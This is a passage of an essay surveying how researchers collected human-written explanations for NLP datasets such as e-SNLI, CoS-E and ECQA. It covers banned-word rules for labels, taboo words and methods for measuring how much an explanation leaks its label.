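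Workers chose a label, highlighted words in the hypothesis and wrote an explanation of at most 60 words. They were told to use the highlighted words, spelled exactly, but the check again required only half of them. Each batch of ten pairs also included one whose label three of the researchers had agreed on, and workers could not submit the batch until they had labelled that pair correctly. Only about 62% of the pairs stayed neutral. In a new sample of 150, the share of wrong labels had fallen to 12%.

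Do and colleagues then graded 100 of the new explanations, giving partial credit as in the e-SNLI audit, and found 83.5% relevance. They had earlier sampled 100 pairs with reused e-SNLI explanations and judged only 57% of the explanations relevant among the correctly labeled pairs. One of the irrelevant ones was "Cooking in his apartment is cooking", which makes sense next to the original caption but doesn't describe the photograph. According to a new explanation for the same photograph, the picture is not clear enough to show that the man is making dumplings.

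The e-SNLI workers had followed much the same writing rules, so the gap of 26.5 percentage points does not measure the effect of those rules. The gap more likely arose because the new workers saw the photographs. The samples also contained different mixes of labels, and the new workers chose the labels they explained.

### Are templates a fault?

The e-SNLI filter removed copied sentences but left a lot of repetition. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, listed 28 patterns that match most of the dataset's explanations. Thirteen belong to entailment, such as "X is a type of Y" and "X implies Y". Six belong to neutral, such as "not all X are Y", and nine to contradiction, such as "X is the opposite of Y". The researchers call the patterns a natural consequence of the task and the dataset, and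 point out that the instructions did not ask for them.

Wiegreffe and Marasović ask how these patterns differ from the ones the researchers had thrown out as uninformative. They argue that good explanations for some tasks have a regular structure. They recommend that researchers study how people explain a task before collecting data on a large scale, and build any structure they find into the form. They also want researchers to warn in the documentation that templates can affect models trained on the text.

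In the discarded templates, X and Y are whole sentences that the worker can paste in without thinking, whereas most of the 28 patterns require the worker to find the few words that matter. "Not every patient is a man" follows the neutral pattern "not every X is Y", but the worker had to notice that the two sentences differ only in "patient" and "man". The worker's choice of words explains the label, while the frame mostly indicates which label it is. The pattern is therefore harmless to a reader who already knows the label, but a problem for anyone who wants to keep the label out of the text.

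The e-SNLI rules may also have contributed more to the patterns than the phrase "natural consequence" suggests. For a contradiction, workers had to highlight a word in each sentence, reuse at least half of the highlighted words, and add other words to connect them. "X is not Y" is about the shortest sentence that meets these rules, and workers had a reason to keep their sentences short. Without a version of the dataset collected under looser rules, we cannot say how much of the regularity comes from the task rather than the rules.

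The habits of a few busy workers could be another cause. The paper reports an average of 860 explanations for each of its 6,325 workers, but that would total more than five million, and the true average must be below 100. The reported standard deviation of 403 suggests that some workers wrote many times the true average.

*SemEval-2020 Task 4* (2020) asked workers to explain in one sentence why a statement makes no sense. The rules banned patterns such as "XXX is not for YYY", as well as answers that merely added "not" or "can't" to the statement. Two of the researchers read the answers and rejected those that clearly broke the rules. The ban suits this task because workers had to give a reason. If the statement were "He drank petrol for breakfast", "Petrol is not for drinking" would only repeat that something is wrong, whereas "Petrol is poisonous" would explain why.

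*COPA-SSE* (2022) instead required workers to explain, in short, structured statements, why one event was the likely cause or effect of another. Workers wrote the beginning and end of each statement freely and chose the relation between them from a list taken from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. In one example, the question is why a team lost a game, and the answer is that its best player was injured. The explanation is that a player is part of a team, an injured player causes the team not to work properly, and this causes it to lose. The format makes each step visible, but it also produces awkward English such as "Paper clip can be done to keep papers together."

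### One reason for every option

ECQA explanations have no fixed wording, but each one covers why the right option is right and why each of the others is wrong. ECQA uses the same commonsense questions as version 1.11 of CoS-E, each with five options. One question asks what you are waiting alongside when you are in a reception area, and the correct option is "people". The CoS-E explanation, that people wait in a reception area, merely joins the question to the answer. The ECQA explanation adds that you cannot wait along with a motel, a hotel, a chair or a hospital.

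Unlike a minimum word count, this rule specifies what workers must write about. A worker who has to address five options cannot finish in four words, and padding does not make up for a missing option. The e-SNLI rule for entailment similarly required completeness, and workers often left out arguments, but here a checker can compare the explanation with the list of options.

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) takes the additional commonsense knowledge in ECQA explanations as a sign that they are of higher quality than those in CoS-E. It also finds that every ECQA explanation begins with the correct option before discussing the others. A reader or a model could therefore identify the answer from the order alone, even if the reasons were poor. To prevent this, the paper shuffles the sentences within each explanation.

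## Forbidding the label

A banned-word rule forbids workers from using certain words in an explanation, usually the words of the label. Researchers use these rules because a sentence that names the label can look like an explanation without giving a reason. One CoS-E question asks where a human can find clothes that aren't pants, and the correct option is "dress shop". The worker wrote, "dress shop can a human find clothes that aren't pants." This puts the answer in front of words from the question but doesn't explain why a dress shop would stock other clothes.

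*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* compared workers' CoS-E explanations for 100 questions with statements made by filling the correct answer into each question, such as "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants." It asked people which text they would use to explain the answer to someone without the necessary background knowledge. People rejected both texts for 92 questions. They preferred the worker's explanation for three and the constructed statement for five, so the CoS-E explanations were no better than the question with its answer filled in.

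A ban rules out this kind of answer, but it does not make workers write a better one. In the same paper, a researcher sorted all 1,221 explanations in the development set of CoS-E version 1.11 by hand:

| | Adds background knowledge | Adds none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reveals the answer | 82 (6.7%) | 547 (44.8%) |
| Does not reveal it | 59 (4.8%) | 533 (43.7%) |

In CoS-E, explanations that left out the answer were no more likely to include background knowledge (10%) than those that revealed it (13%). Asked why a person would like a large house, for example, one worker wrote only "This word is most relevant". But CoS-E had no ban on stating the answer, so these workers were not trying to avoid it. Careful workers might respond differently to a ban.

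### VQA-X and ACT-X

Park and colleagues report no ban on repeating the answer in VQA-X explanations. In the explanation "they are on a snowboard in snowboarding outfit", both "snowboard" and "snowboarding" repeat the answer. Without those words, a reader would learn only that they are on something in some outfit.

ACT-X banned workers from using the label in their explanations. One worker explained "juggling" by writing that a man holds two balls in one hand while another ball is in the air above his other hand. Without the ban, the worker could have written that the man is juggling some balls.

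The two datasets differ in other ways, including ACT-X's ten-word minimum, so we cannot attribute the contrast to the ban alone. The same ban would also have had little effect on much of VQA-X, because many of its answers are "yes" or "no". The researchers would have had to ban "arrest", a word from the question, to stop a worker from restating that the Vancouver police can arrest people.

Like the ten-word minimum, the ACT-X ban seems to have been only a request. Park and colleagues do not say how many workers complied, and the instruction does not specify what counts as mentioning an activity. A worker explaining "mountain biking" might reasonably think "mountain" was allowed.

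Output from the model trained on ACT-X suggests that workers did use parts of labels. For a photograph of mountain biking, the model generated "he is riding a bicycle down a mountain path in a mountainous area". When it misclassified manual labour as power yoga, its explanation mentioned a yoga mat and a yoga pose. This evidence is indirect, because the model learned its wording from the workers' text but can combine words in ways that no worker did.

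### A checker for "mowing lawn"

To enforce the rule automatically, Park and colleagues would have had to define "mentioning". For the label "mowing lawn", they could have chosen among four checks, from loosest to strictest:

- An exact-phrase check looks for "mowing lawn".
- A whole-word check looks for "mowing" or "lawn".
- A stem check looks for any word that begins with "mow" or "lawn".
- A synonym check also looks for words with similar meanings, such as "cut", "trim", "grass" and "turf", with any ending.

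The model of Park and colleagues generated this explanation for a photograph with that label:

> he is pushing a lawn mower over a grassy lawn

No worker wrote this sentence, but it has exactly the ten words that the ACT-X instructions required. It can be rewritten to describe only the machine, the man's posture and the cut grass:

> he is leaning forward and pushing a wheeled machine by its handle, and the grass behind it is shorter than the grass in front

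| Check | Model's sentence | Rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact phrase | Passes | Passes |
| Whole words | Fails on "lawn" (twice) | Passes |
| Stems | Fails on "lawn" (twice) and "mower" | Passes |
| Synonyms | Fails on "lawn" (twice), "mower" and "grassy" | Fails on "grass" (twice) |

The exact-phrase check is nearly useless because English speakers say "mowing the lawn", which doesn't match the banned phrase "mowing lawn". For the same reason, the check rarely blocks a good explanation.

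The whole-word check catches both the model's sentence and "he is mowing the lawn". It misses "he is pushing a lawnmower" because "lawn" is only part of a word there. It also blocks some good evidence, such as "half of the lawn is shorter than the other half", but the worker can fix this by replacing "lawn" with "grass".

The stem check catches "lawnmower". Researchers should test standard software before using it for this, since the widely used Porter stemmer reduces "mowing" to "mow" but leaves "mower" unchanged. Short stems can also block unrelated words. For the label "skiing", a check for words beginning with "ski" would reject "skin" and "skirt". With "mowing lawn", the main drawback is that workers can't use "mower", the ordinary name for the most important object in the photograph.

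Only the synonym check catches "he is cutting the grass", which restates the label in other words. But it also blocks the rewrite, which uses "grass" to describe evidence. The researchers could ban the phrase "cutting the grass" instead, but then a worker could write "he is making the grass shorter". A list of words cannot distinguish a restatement from a description that uses the same words, so a person has to read the text.

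For this label, the whole-word check is probably the best compromise. It stops the most obvious restatement and barely hinders workers who meant to give evidence. Stricter checks also require more writing for the same fixed payment. The rewrite has 24 words, compared with ten in the model's sentence.

As with the juggling explanations, most people who read the rewrite would still guess the label. Banning the label can push workers to give evidence, but readers can still infer the label when the evidence is good. Researchers who need to know how much the text reveals have to run an explanation-only test.

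### When the label's words are the evidence

Banning the label sometimes blocks a word the worker needs. In the earlier version of their paper, Park and colleagues argue that explanations of kayaking and windsurfing should mention the right equipment, such as the kayak or the sail. A stem check for "kayaking" would also block "kayak". A worker might then write "a narrow boat", which could also describe a canoe, and canoeing is one of the activities the explanation needs to rule out.

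Forbidding the label rules out even more words when the label has two parts. The ACT-X model misclassified a photograph labelled "Cello, Sitting" as "Guitar, Sitting", and generated the explanation that the woman was "sitting on a chair in front of a microphone and strumming a guitar". A whole-word check would block both "sitting" and "guitar". A worker would have to describe the woman's posture and the instrument's shape instead, which takes more effort and some knowledge of instruments. But this description would be easier to check against the photograph than the word "guitar" alone.

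Other labels are easy to replace. The VQA-X model's explanation for the answer "Christmas" mentioned a Christmas tree glowing with lights. "A decorated fir tree" would give the same evidence without the label. Whether a ban does harm therefore depends on the label, and researchers can find the labels that are hard to avoid by trying to write a few explanations themselves.

### How often CoS-E explanations contain the answer

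CoS-E workers were free to name the answer, and Rajani and colleagues found that 58% of the explanations in version 1.0 contain it. They also tested how much the explanations helped BERT when given during both training and evaluation. In one version of the test, they used only explanations that shared no word with any answer option.

| Text added to the question | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 63.8% |
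| Explanations sharing no word with any option | 67.6% |
| Words that workers highlighted in the question | 70.0% |
| All explanations | 89.8% |

The restricted explanations beat the baseline by 3.8 points, while the full set beat it by 26. Only 23% of the explanations met the restriction, and the paper does not report what happened to the other questions, so the difference may not be due only to naming the answer.

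The 3.8-point gain in accuracy could mean a negligible benefit or a large one, depending on what Rajani and colleagues did with the questions that had no explanations. If they dropped these questions, they trained the model on about 1,750 questions instead of 7,610 and evaluated it on roughly 220 instead of 950. Accuracy on so few questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The remaining questions might also be easier or harder than average. If the researchers instead kept the questions without explanations, only 23% of the questions had extra text to help the model, and the gain on those would have to be about 17 points to raise the overall figure by 3.8.

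The restriction was also stricter than a label ban, because it excluded explanations that mentioned a wrong option, including those that argued by elimination. The researchers applied it to text that workers had already written, so the experiment cannot show what the workers who named the answer would have written instead under a real ban.

Rajani and colleagues call the whole setting unfair because the workers knew the correct answer when they wrote the explanations. They present the 89.8% only as an upper bound on what explanations could contribute.

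*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* allows a cleaner comparison. Its researchers trained T5, another pretrained language model, with all the CoS-E explanations, then reported its accuracy separately for each of the four hand-sorted groups:

| Group of explanations | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Reveals the answer, adds background knowledge | 97.6% |
| Reveals the answer, adds none | 96.3% |
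| Does not reveal the answer, adds background knowledge | 71.2% |
| Does not reveal the answer, adds none | 58.0% |

A version of T5 that never saw any explanations got 57.0% of all the questions right. Background knowledge therefore seems to help even when the text does not reveal the answer, although only 59 questions have such text, and the standard error for them is about 6 points.

Revealing the answer helped the model far more, with or without a reason. One worker explained why a cheap book would be found in a "discount store" by writing "discount shop retail shop". Another explained why a basketball with a hole would not be full of air by writing "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." The first kind of explanation is better if judged only by the model's accuracy, so some methods for scoring explanation models adjust for leakage.

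### When the form reveals the label

In natural language inference, the labels are technical terms that workers have little reason to use. Banning "neutral" would not have changed the explanation "Not every patient is a man", whose form is typical for neutral pairs. To hide the label, researchers would have to ban phrases such as "not every", "just because" and "implies". But those phrases express the logical relation the worker is supposed to explain.

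Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tried a ban of this kind on a related task, in which workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. In such data, a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone, because some words are much more common under one label than the others.

The researchers collected the data in five rounds. After each round, they measured how strongly each word went with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

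PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

The fraction is how often the word and label occur together, divided by how often they would if they were independent. If "never" appears in 2% of all hypotheses but in 5% of those written for contradiction, the fraction is 2.5 and its logarithm is positive. From the second round on, workers in two of the three groups could not use words with high scores for the label they were writing for. Each round added five to seven words to the ban.

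Workers could earn a small bonus for using a word that the researchers had banned only for another label. A word that appears equally often under every label no longer helps anyone guess the label, so this may work better than removing the word altogether.

Models scored about 5 points lower on data from the two groups with bans than on data from the group without them, which suggests that the data collected with bans had fewer shortcuts. Its quality seems to have been only slightly lower. When other workers checked the examples, 93.7% passed in the group without bans, compared with 89.8% and 91.4% in the groups with them. But training on the new data did not make models more accurate on other datasets.

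Parrish and colleagues also offered these two groups bonuses for meeting 12 other constraints, such as using a synonym or changing the style of the sentence, so the effect of the ban alone is unknown. The result also may not carry over to explanations, because a worker who cannot write "never" in a hypothesis can choose a different false statement, while a worker explaining a contradiction still has to say that two things conflict.

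### Taboo words in image labelling and paraphrasing

Most experiments with banned words come from tasks in which researchers want variety. In the ESP Game, introduced in 2004, two players saw the same image and each wrote a one-word label for it. If they wrote the same word, it became a label for the image and was "taboo" for later pairs, who had to find a different one.

Larson, Zheng and colleagues extended the idea to whole sentences in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity* (2020). To collect varied examples of what people might say to a digital assistant, they paid workers to paraphrase requests. They used a simple classifier to find the words most typical of each kind of request, and an automatic check blocked any paraphrase that contained them.

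One example is the question "What is the capital of Florida?" With no banned words, workers stayed close to the original. When "florida" was banned, one worker wrote about the capital of the sunshine state. When "capital" was banned, another asked where Florida's seat of government is.

The researchers repeated this with samples from five datasets. As the number of banned words rose from zero to six, the number of different words in the paraphrases increased in every dataset, by between 6% and 42%. The paraphrases also became harder for BERT to classify, and on one dataset BERT's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 74.5%.

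*ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2023) compared two sets of paraphrases that Larson and colleagues had collected from workers, one set collected using taboo words and the other without them. The two sets share their first round, because there were no taboo words until workers had written something.

| | Without taboo words | With taboo words |
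| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrases collected | 6,091 | 5,999 |
| Exact duplicates | 442 | 58 |
| Different words used | 946 | 1,487 |
| Average difference in sentence structure | 13.7 | 15.5 |

The last row gives the average number of edits needed to turn the grammatical structure of one paraphrase into that of another paraphrase of the same kind of request. Taboo words thus increased variety in grammar as well as vocabulary.

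Some of the new wording was strange. One worker who could not use "tires" or "change" asked, "when do i need new shoes on my car?" Another, who had to avoid "checks" and "ordering", wrote "i need to order new cheques". A whole-word check cannot catch "order" or "cheques", because one has a different ending and the other a British spelling. Larson and colleagues found that paraphrases sometimes became odder as the list of taboo words grew, and suggest that two words may be enough. They checked the paraphrases by hand for changes in meaning but do not report how many failed.

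Because the automatic check blocked violations, the data cannot show how often workers would have ignored a written instruction alone. ChatGPT had only a written instruction, and Cegin and colleagues found that the 2023 version they used broke the rule in 167 of 1,950 paraphrases with three taboo words and in 331 of 1,950 with six. It also produced awkward substitutes, such as "Which area has an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters?" for a question about where to find a bank. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024) reports that language models used a larger vocabulary with taboo words in nearly every comparison, but the increase was not statistically significant.

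None of these tasks involved writing explanations. A paraphrase should keep the meaning and change the words, so "seat of government" is a good answer when "capital" is banned. In an explanation of the label "mowing lawn", the same approach would produce "he is cutting the grass", which is the restatement that the ban was meant to prevent. These experiments suggest that workers often respond to a banned word by finding another name for the same thing, so researchers who ban a label should also tell workers what to write instead, such as what they can see in the photograph.

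### Placeholders

Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, banned the label in explanations and gave workers a substitute for it. The task was to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two options. In one example, Katrina could afford a new car and Monica could not, since ___ had a high-paying job, and the worker had to explain why the answer is Katrina.

The instructions asked for a general if-then rule that used X and Y instead of the two options, and an in-browser check blocked explanations that named either option. For this sentence, a worker wrote that if X has a well-paid job, then X can afford expensive purchases. The rule does not mention Katrina, so a reader needs the original sentence to work out who X is.

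Placeholders remove the need for odd synonyms and encourage workers to write rules that apply to more than one case. For example, the rule "If X is larger than Y, then X does not fit in Y" explains sentences about tweezers in a purse, documents in a file and a stove in a kitchen.

But general rules can be hard to write. Saha and colleagues collected explanations for the 500 sentences that were easiest for a model, the 500 that were hardest and 100 in between. For the hardest sentences, workers wrote a suitably general explanation only about two-thirds of the time. One of these sentences says that Helen was curious about how a ball broke a window, because something was hard. The worker had to argue that if X breaking is surprising, X must have been hard.

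The check also doesn't detect rules that make no sense. GPT-3, a language model that the researchers compared with the workers, produced "If X is hot, then Y should be worn" for a choice between a sweater and a T-shirt. This rule avoids naming either option but doesn't explain the choice.

Placeholders suit this task because the two options are people or things that can fill the same role in a rule. They would be less useful in ACT-X, where a worker could write that someone doing X pushes a machine over grass. X would only stand in for the label and would not make the evidence clearer.

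### General statements in QuaRTz

*QuaRTz* (2019) contains 3,864 two-option questions, each paired with one of about 400 sentences of general knowledge. One question, quoted in *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation* (2025), asks what happens to a city's air quality when the city starts producing more pollutants. The options are "increases" and "decreases", and the paired sentence is "More pollutants mean poorer air quality."

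The statement supports "decreases" here, but it would support "increases" if the city had started producing fewer pollutants. It describes how two quantities are related, but the direction in which one of them moved appears only in the question. Someone who sees just the statement and the options therefore cannot tell which question it belongs to.

A banned-word check would sometimes reject such statements for no good reason. Another question is whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, and the statement is that a denser substance is heavier than the same volume of a less dense one. The statement contains the word "heavier" but does not reveal whether the question is about the feathers or the bricks.

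The drawback is that readers have to apply the statement themselves, which can be difficult. One question asks whether the water got warmer or cooler as a swimmer neared the ocean's surface. The statement is "Water density increases as salinity and pressure increase, or as temperature decreases." It doesn't mention the surface, so the reader has to connect depth, pressure, density and temperature to use it.

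*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* uses the statements as explanations, although they were not written as such. T5 answered 70.9% of the questions correctly without the statements and 81.5% with them in both training and testing, so text can help a model without giving away the answer.

But the model needed many examples to benefit. When only 5% of the training questions came with a statement, its accuracy was 67.9%, lower than when none did. In CoS-E, the same share of explanations was enough for 89.0% accuracy on questions where the explanation revealed the answer and added nothing else. The tasks differ, but a likely reason is that a model can quickly learn to match a word in the explanation to one of the options, whereas in QuaRTz it has to learn how to use the statement.

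## Measuring how much an explanation gives the label away

Even when workers are banned from using the label in an explanation, a reader may still be able to guess it from the other words. To measure this leakage, researchers can, from least to most effort, search the explanations for the label's words, train a classifier to guess the label from the explanation, ask people to make the same guess, or read and sort the explanations by hand. These methods often give different results. On version 1.11 of CoS-E, a classifier guessed the answer correctly from 69% of the explanations, while people did so from 43%.

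### Searching for the label's words

A script can count in seconds how many explanations contain the label. The 58% figure for CoS-E version 1.0 comes from such a count.

Such counts miss paraphrases. Rajani and colleagues quote a question about what feeling you can get from knitting, with the options "relaxation", "your" and "arthritis". The worker wrote, "Your are focusing on a repetitive task", which points to relaxation without using the word. A script that searched for all three options would find only "your".

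Counts of explanations that name the label also include some that mislead anyone who hasn't seen the question. Hase and colleagues give the example of a question about where there is likely to be more than just a kosher restaurant, with the options New York City, Jewish neighbourhoods and Jerusalem. The correct option is New York City, but the worker wrote, "kosher restaurant is not in new york city." The researchers guessed wrong when they tried to work out the answer from this sentence alone.

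Word matching is almost useless for natural language inference, where the form of an explanation often reveals the label without naming it.

### Training a classifier to guess

In an explanation-only test, a person or a model predicts the label from the explanation, without the input. To run the test with a classifier, researchers train it on explanations and their labels, then measure its accuracy on explanations left out of training. In multiple-choice tasks, they also give the classifier the answer options, since these change from one question to the next.

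Random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two options, 33% with three and 20% with five. Accuracy therefore overstates the share of explanations that leak, because some correct guesses are luck. Suppose that a share k of the explanations reveals the label and the classifier guesses at random on the rest. With n options, its accuracy a is:

a = k + (1 − k) / n

Solving for k gives:

k = (a − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

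An accuracy of 60% would thus mean that 20% of the explanations leak the label if there are two options, 40% if there are three and 50% if there are five. The correction is rough, because an explanation that mentions a wrong option can make guesses worse than random.

Camburu and colleagues ran the test on e-SNLI and got 96.83% of the labels right. Rajani and colleagues ran it on CoS-E version 1.0 by giving BERT the explanation in place of the question, and reached 84.5% accuracy. When they replaced the question with only the words workers had highlighted in it, accuracy was 53.0%. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) used T5 on both datasets and on the later version of CoS-E.

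| Dataset | Options | Classifier | Accuracy | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | 3 | Camburu and colleagues | 96.83% | 95% |
| e-SNLI | 3 | Wiegreffe and colleagues | 97.67% | 97% |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 3 | Rajani and colleagues | 84.5% | 77% |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 3 | Wiegreffe and colleagues | 84.84% | 77% |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 5 | Wiegreffe and colleagues | 68.63% | 61% |

Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the label about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E version 1.0. They used T5 as a simulator, a model that tries to predict another's answer. They counted an explanation as leaking whenever T5 guessed correctly from the explanation alone, so the estimates include lucky guesses.

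Duplicate explanations could account for most of the drop in accuracy on version 1.11, so the drop does not mean that its writers were more careful not to give the label away. Hase and colleagues report that about 20% of the version's explanations belong to a small set of duplicates unrelated to the question. If a classifier got 84.84% right on the other four-fifths and guessed among five options on the duplicates, its accuracy would be about 72%.

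T5 answered more accurately from explanations alone than from questions alone. The differences Wiegreffe and colleagues report imply that T5 got about 69% right on CoS-E version 1.0 from the question alone, compared with 84.84% from the explanation alone. The gap was smaller on version 1.11 (62% and 69%) and on e-SNLI (91% and 98%).

A classifier's accuracy does not show which words gave the label away. To find them, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, train a small model on the explanations alone and calculate how much each word contributes to its predictions across the dataset. They prefer a small model because it cannot learn to reason, so its predictions should depend on shortcuts such as a restated label.

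### VQA-X and ACT-X

Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis came closest to an explanation-only test of VQA-X and ACT-X in *NLX-GPT* (2022). They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict answers from the workers' explanations. Its accuracy was 65.09% on ACT-X and 86.35% on VQA-X.

Only the ACT-X figure measures what the explanation reveals by itself, because activity recognition has no question. With 397 activities, a random guess would be right about 0.25% of the time. The ACT-X workers were asked not to name the activity, but a classifier could still identify it from the explanation about two-thirds of the time.

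Good evidence for an activity also points to the activity, so this does not mean that the ban failed. For "swimming", a model that Sammani and colleagues trained to write explanations generated the explanation that the man "is in a pool and is moving his arms and legs". This would pass any check for the label, but almost anyone could guess the activity from it. To find out how much the ban reduced leakage, researchers would need explanations of the same photographs from workers who were free to name the activity.

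On VQA-X, the classifier saw the question as well as the explanation. A question such as "Is it raining?" already narrows the answer to yes or no, and Sammani and colleagues do not report how well the classifier did with the question alone. They also left out 37 test questions whose answers never appeared in the training data. We therefore cannot tell from the 86.35% result how much VQA-X explanations give away the answer, or whether they give away more than ACT-X explanations do.

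### Asking people to guess

Rajani and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers 400 explanations from CoS-E without the questions and asked them to choose the most appropriate answer. With three options, the workers chose correctly 52% of the time.

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* reports a similar test on 100 questions from CoS-E version 1.11 and ECQA. Three people judged each explanation, choosing one of five options or saying that they could not tell. The majority answer was correct for 43% of the CoS-E explanations and 78% of the ECQA explanations. Agreement was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

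The fall from 52% to 43% in CoS-E is misleading because the two tests had different chance levels. Corrected for chance, the 52% score on the three-option test means that about 28% of the explanations gave the answer away. For version 1.11, the corrected figure is 29% if people always guessed when unsure, and 43% if they always admitted that they could not tell. People may therefore have found the later explanations slightly more revealing, despite their lower raw score. The use of majority votes makes the comparison even less certain.

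The high figure for ECQA partly reflects its format, since each explanation says why one option is right and the others are wrong. The instructions for the guessing test may also have raised it. They included a worked example about playing with a dog, where the reader could tell the answer was "fun" because the text rejected all the other options. This showed people how to find the answer in an ECQA explanation even if they did not follow its reasoning.

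### Why classifiers and people differ

The clearest comparison is on CoS-E version 1.0, where BERT got 84.5% right and people got 52%, choosing from the same three options. Unlike the people, BERT had trained on thousands of explanations paired with their answers, so it could learn how these workers wrote.

In e-SNLI, the writers' habits are especially informative about the label. A classifier trained on half a million explanations can learn that "not every X is Y" usually goes with "neutral", whatever X and Y are and whether or not the reason is any good. CoS-E has no fixed set of labels, so a classifier has to use other patterns, such as which words in an explanation tend to match the correct option.

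In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested a BERT model trained on whole e-SNLI pairs by showing it only the highlighted words, and its accuracy fell. When they also trained it on highlighted words, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Both tests used the same words, so the improvement came from what the model had learned about highlights.

Carton and colleagues think this near-perfect accuracy is probably due to leakage, which they define as information about the label that goes beyond what the words mean. They point out that e-SNLI workers had different instructions for each label. A model could therefore learn that a pair with no highlights in the premise is neutral, without understanding either sentence.

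People who know a task well can come close to a classifier, so practice is not the only difference. In the study by Hase and colleagues, three of the researchers tried to guess the labels of 600 CoS-E and e-SNLI items from the explanation alone. Some explanations came from workers and others from a model. No researcher saw the same item both with and without its input.

| | Researchers guessed correctly | Researchers guessed wrongly |
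| --- | --- | --- |
| T5 guessed correctly | 341 | 45 |
| T5 guessed wrongly | 87 | 127 |

The researchers guessed the label correctly on 428 items and T5 on 386. The researchers chose a sample with roughly equal numbers of items that T5 could and could not guess, so these totals do not show how common leakage is in either dataset.

Many of the 87 items in the bottom row, which Hase and colleagues treat as leaks that the model missed, may be lucky guesses. All the items had three options, so random guesses would have been right on about 71 of the 214 that T5 got wrong. The researchers' 88% success rate on the items that T5 could guess is more informative. It suggests that the 52% on CoS-E partly reflects how careful or experienced the Mechanical Turk workers were, though the 600 items also included e-SNLI pairs and text written by a model.

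### Asking people whether an explanation leaks

Researchers can also show people the question, the correct answer and the explanation, and ask them directly whether the explanation gives the answer away. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Mechanical Turk workers saw CoS-E and ECQA explanations side by side for 120 questions. They judged whether each explanation leaked the answer and which, if either, added background knowledge that would help someone answer the question.

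The researchers later repeated the study on the same 120 questions, showing each worker-written explanation beside a model-generated one. The table gives results for the worker-written explanations only.

| Explanation | Shown beside | Leaks the answer | Adds background knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoS-E | ECQA | 43.3% | 30.0% |
| CoS-E | Model's explanation | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| ECQA | CoS-E | 83.3% | 85.8% |
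| ECQA | Model's explanation | 89.2% | 63% |

ECQA explanations were more informative than CoS-E explanations in both rounds, and they also leaked more about the label. The paper's abstract and introduction give percentages for background knowledge that do not match its tables.

The ratings for background knowledge changed considerably between rounds, although the explanations were the same. Raters judged CoS-E explanations more favorably beside a model's text than beside ECQA explanations, and ECQA explanations less favorably without CoS-E for comparison. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the raters were comparing. Raters also often disagreed with each other. In the first round, their agreement on whether explanations leaked the label was only 0.26 for ECQA and 0.30 for CoS-E.

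The rating form defined leakage as writing out the answer or simply combining it with the question. Raters who followed this definition would miss an explanation that reveals the answer through a paraphrase or a typical form. The raters also knew the answer already, so they could only estimate what someone else might guess.

### Sorting explanations by hand

Sorting explanations by hand is the most laborious method. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* audited 1,221 CoS-E explanations this way. Three of the researchers first sorted 100 explanations independently. Their agreement was 0.84 on leakage and 0.65 on background knowledge, which suggests that leaks were easier to recognise than useful facts. One researcher then sorted most of the rest.

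The paper gives one example from each category:

| Category | Share | Correct option | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informative, does not leak | 4.83% | full of air | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." |
| Informative, leaks | 6.72% | mexico | "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country." |
| Neither | 43.65% | lots of space | "This word is most relevant" |
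| Leaks only | 44.80% | discount store | "discount shop retail shop" |

The first question is what would not be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its shape. The answer is "full of air", but someone who read only the explanation might choose another option, "punctured", because of the word "hole". For someone who also reads the question, the explanation supplies the missing step that air escapes through the hole, so the ball cannot be full of air.

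The question about Mexico asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee. The explanation names Mexico, so a reader could pick that answer from a list that also includes a diner and a canteen. It also includes a fact about coffee production that makes the answer more plausible, but not the fact that Mexicans speak Spanish.

The explanation "This word is most relevant" would fit any option of any question, so it doesn't help a reader guess why someone would like a large house or understand the answer afterwards.

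The last question is where you would find a cheap book. The explanation nearly repeats the answer, "discount store", and so distinguishes it from the options "bookstore" and "classroom". But it omits the reason the answer is correct, which is that discount stores charge less.

In the audit, 51.5% of the explanations gave the label away, which is close to what the raters reported. But only 11.5% added background knowledge, compared with the raters' 30.0% and 45.8%. The raters judged fewer questions and compared two explanations at a time, which may have made them more generous. The audit depends heavily on one person's idea of what counts as background knowledge.

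An auditor who reads explanations one at a time can also miss patterns across the whole dataset, such as the fixed order of ECQA explanations. Reading is better for finding text unrelated to the question, such as the pasted sentence about rivers and valleys.

### Is leakage a fault?

Hase and colleagues expect explanations to leak the label more often than not, and don't consider an explanation bad for doing so. They think it matters more whether the content helps someone understand the answer in the context of the question. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* takes a similar view of explanations for human readers, because a good reason naturally leads to the answer. Its researchers asked raters about leakage partly so they would notice when an explanation looked good only because it named the answer.

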